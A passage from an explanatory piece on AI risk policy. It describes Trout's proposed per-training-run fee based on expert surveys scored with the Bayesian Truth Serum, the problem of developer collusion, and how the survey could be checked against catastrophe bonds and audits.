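Trout's 2024 proposal would set a fee without a market. Developers would pay the government for each training run that used more than a certain amount of computing power. An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would provide the probabilities. For example, if the agency estimated the harm from a disaster at $1 trillion and the survey put the chance of a training run causing it at 0.01%, the fee for that disaster would be $100 million.

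The hard part is getting honest answers when nobody can check them. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns money if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(share of experts who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

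Suppose experts are asked whether a model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The geometric average of their predictions is that 20% will answer yes, but 30% do. Experts who answer yes score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who answer no score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Experts also earn money for accurate predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will tend to expect more people to say yes than others predict, so a truthful yes will seem to them likely to score well. This works only if experts expect most of the others to be honest too.

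The survey could cover disasters that bond prices can't reflect, including extinction. Respondents could directly estimate the probability of losses between $10 billion and $1 trillion, so nobody would have to extrapolate from smaller disasters, and the answers would contain no load. Developers could report a probability without revealing the security flaw behind it, and their engineers could contribute what they know without breaking insider-trading law.

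Developers would have a reason to give low estimates, because they pay the fees. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards for honesty, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Ignoring those answers would stop a developer from lowering its own fee by lying, but developers could still agree to give low estimates for one another. Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ensure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. Enough independent experts might be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models work for developers or hope to, and some of the rest want AI development to slow down and could gain by exaggerating the risk.

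Participants also couldn't run their own polls shortly before the survey, because the scoring depends on people predicting the answers from what they know privately. Trout says the available studies support the method but that it needs more tests. A bigger worry is that honest experts can all be wrong. The scoring compares their answers with one another, not with what happens, whereas investors who underestimate a risk can lose their principal.

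Trout would use some of the fees to top up safety research projects that developers chose to fund, adding more for projects with more contributors. If four developers gave $1 million each to a project, the formula would bring the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing to $4 million from a single developer.

### Combining the survey with a bond

A government could use the bond to check the survey by asking the experts how likely the bond was to pay out. It would have to ask before the bond sale, because experts who had seen the price might copy it. Suppose they said 10% a year, and investors then bought the bond at a spread of 6%. The buyers would presumably expect to lose less than 6% a year, so either the experts were too pessimistic or the investors had underestimated the risk. If the experts had said 1% instead, officials would have somewhat more reason to trust them about larger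 disasters, which no bond could check.

Their other answers could supply the missing exponent. If they put the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion at 1% and the chance of one above $10 billion at 0.15%, the exponent would be about 0.82 and the government's layer would cost about $106 million a year. The result would still depend on a guess about very rare events, but officials could publish the guess for others to challenge.

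Between surveys, the regulator could use a rise in the bond's spread relative to comparable bonds to decide where to order an audit. It could then raise the fee or halt the newest model only if the auditors found a problem. The audit would provide the independent evidence that Bond and colleagues consider essential, and a developer's rivals would gain less from manipulating the price.
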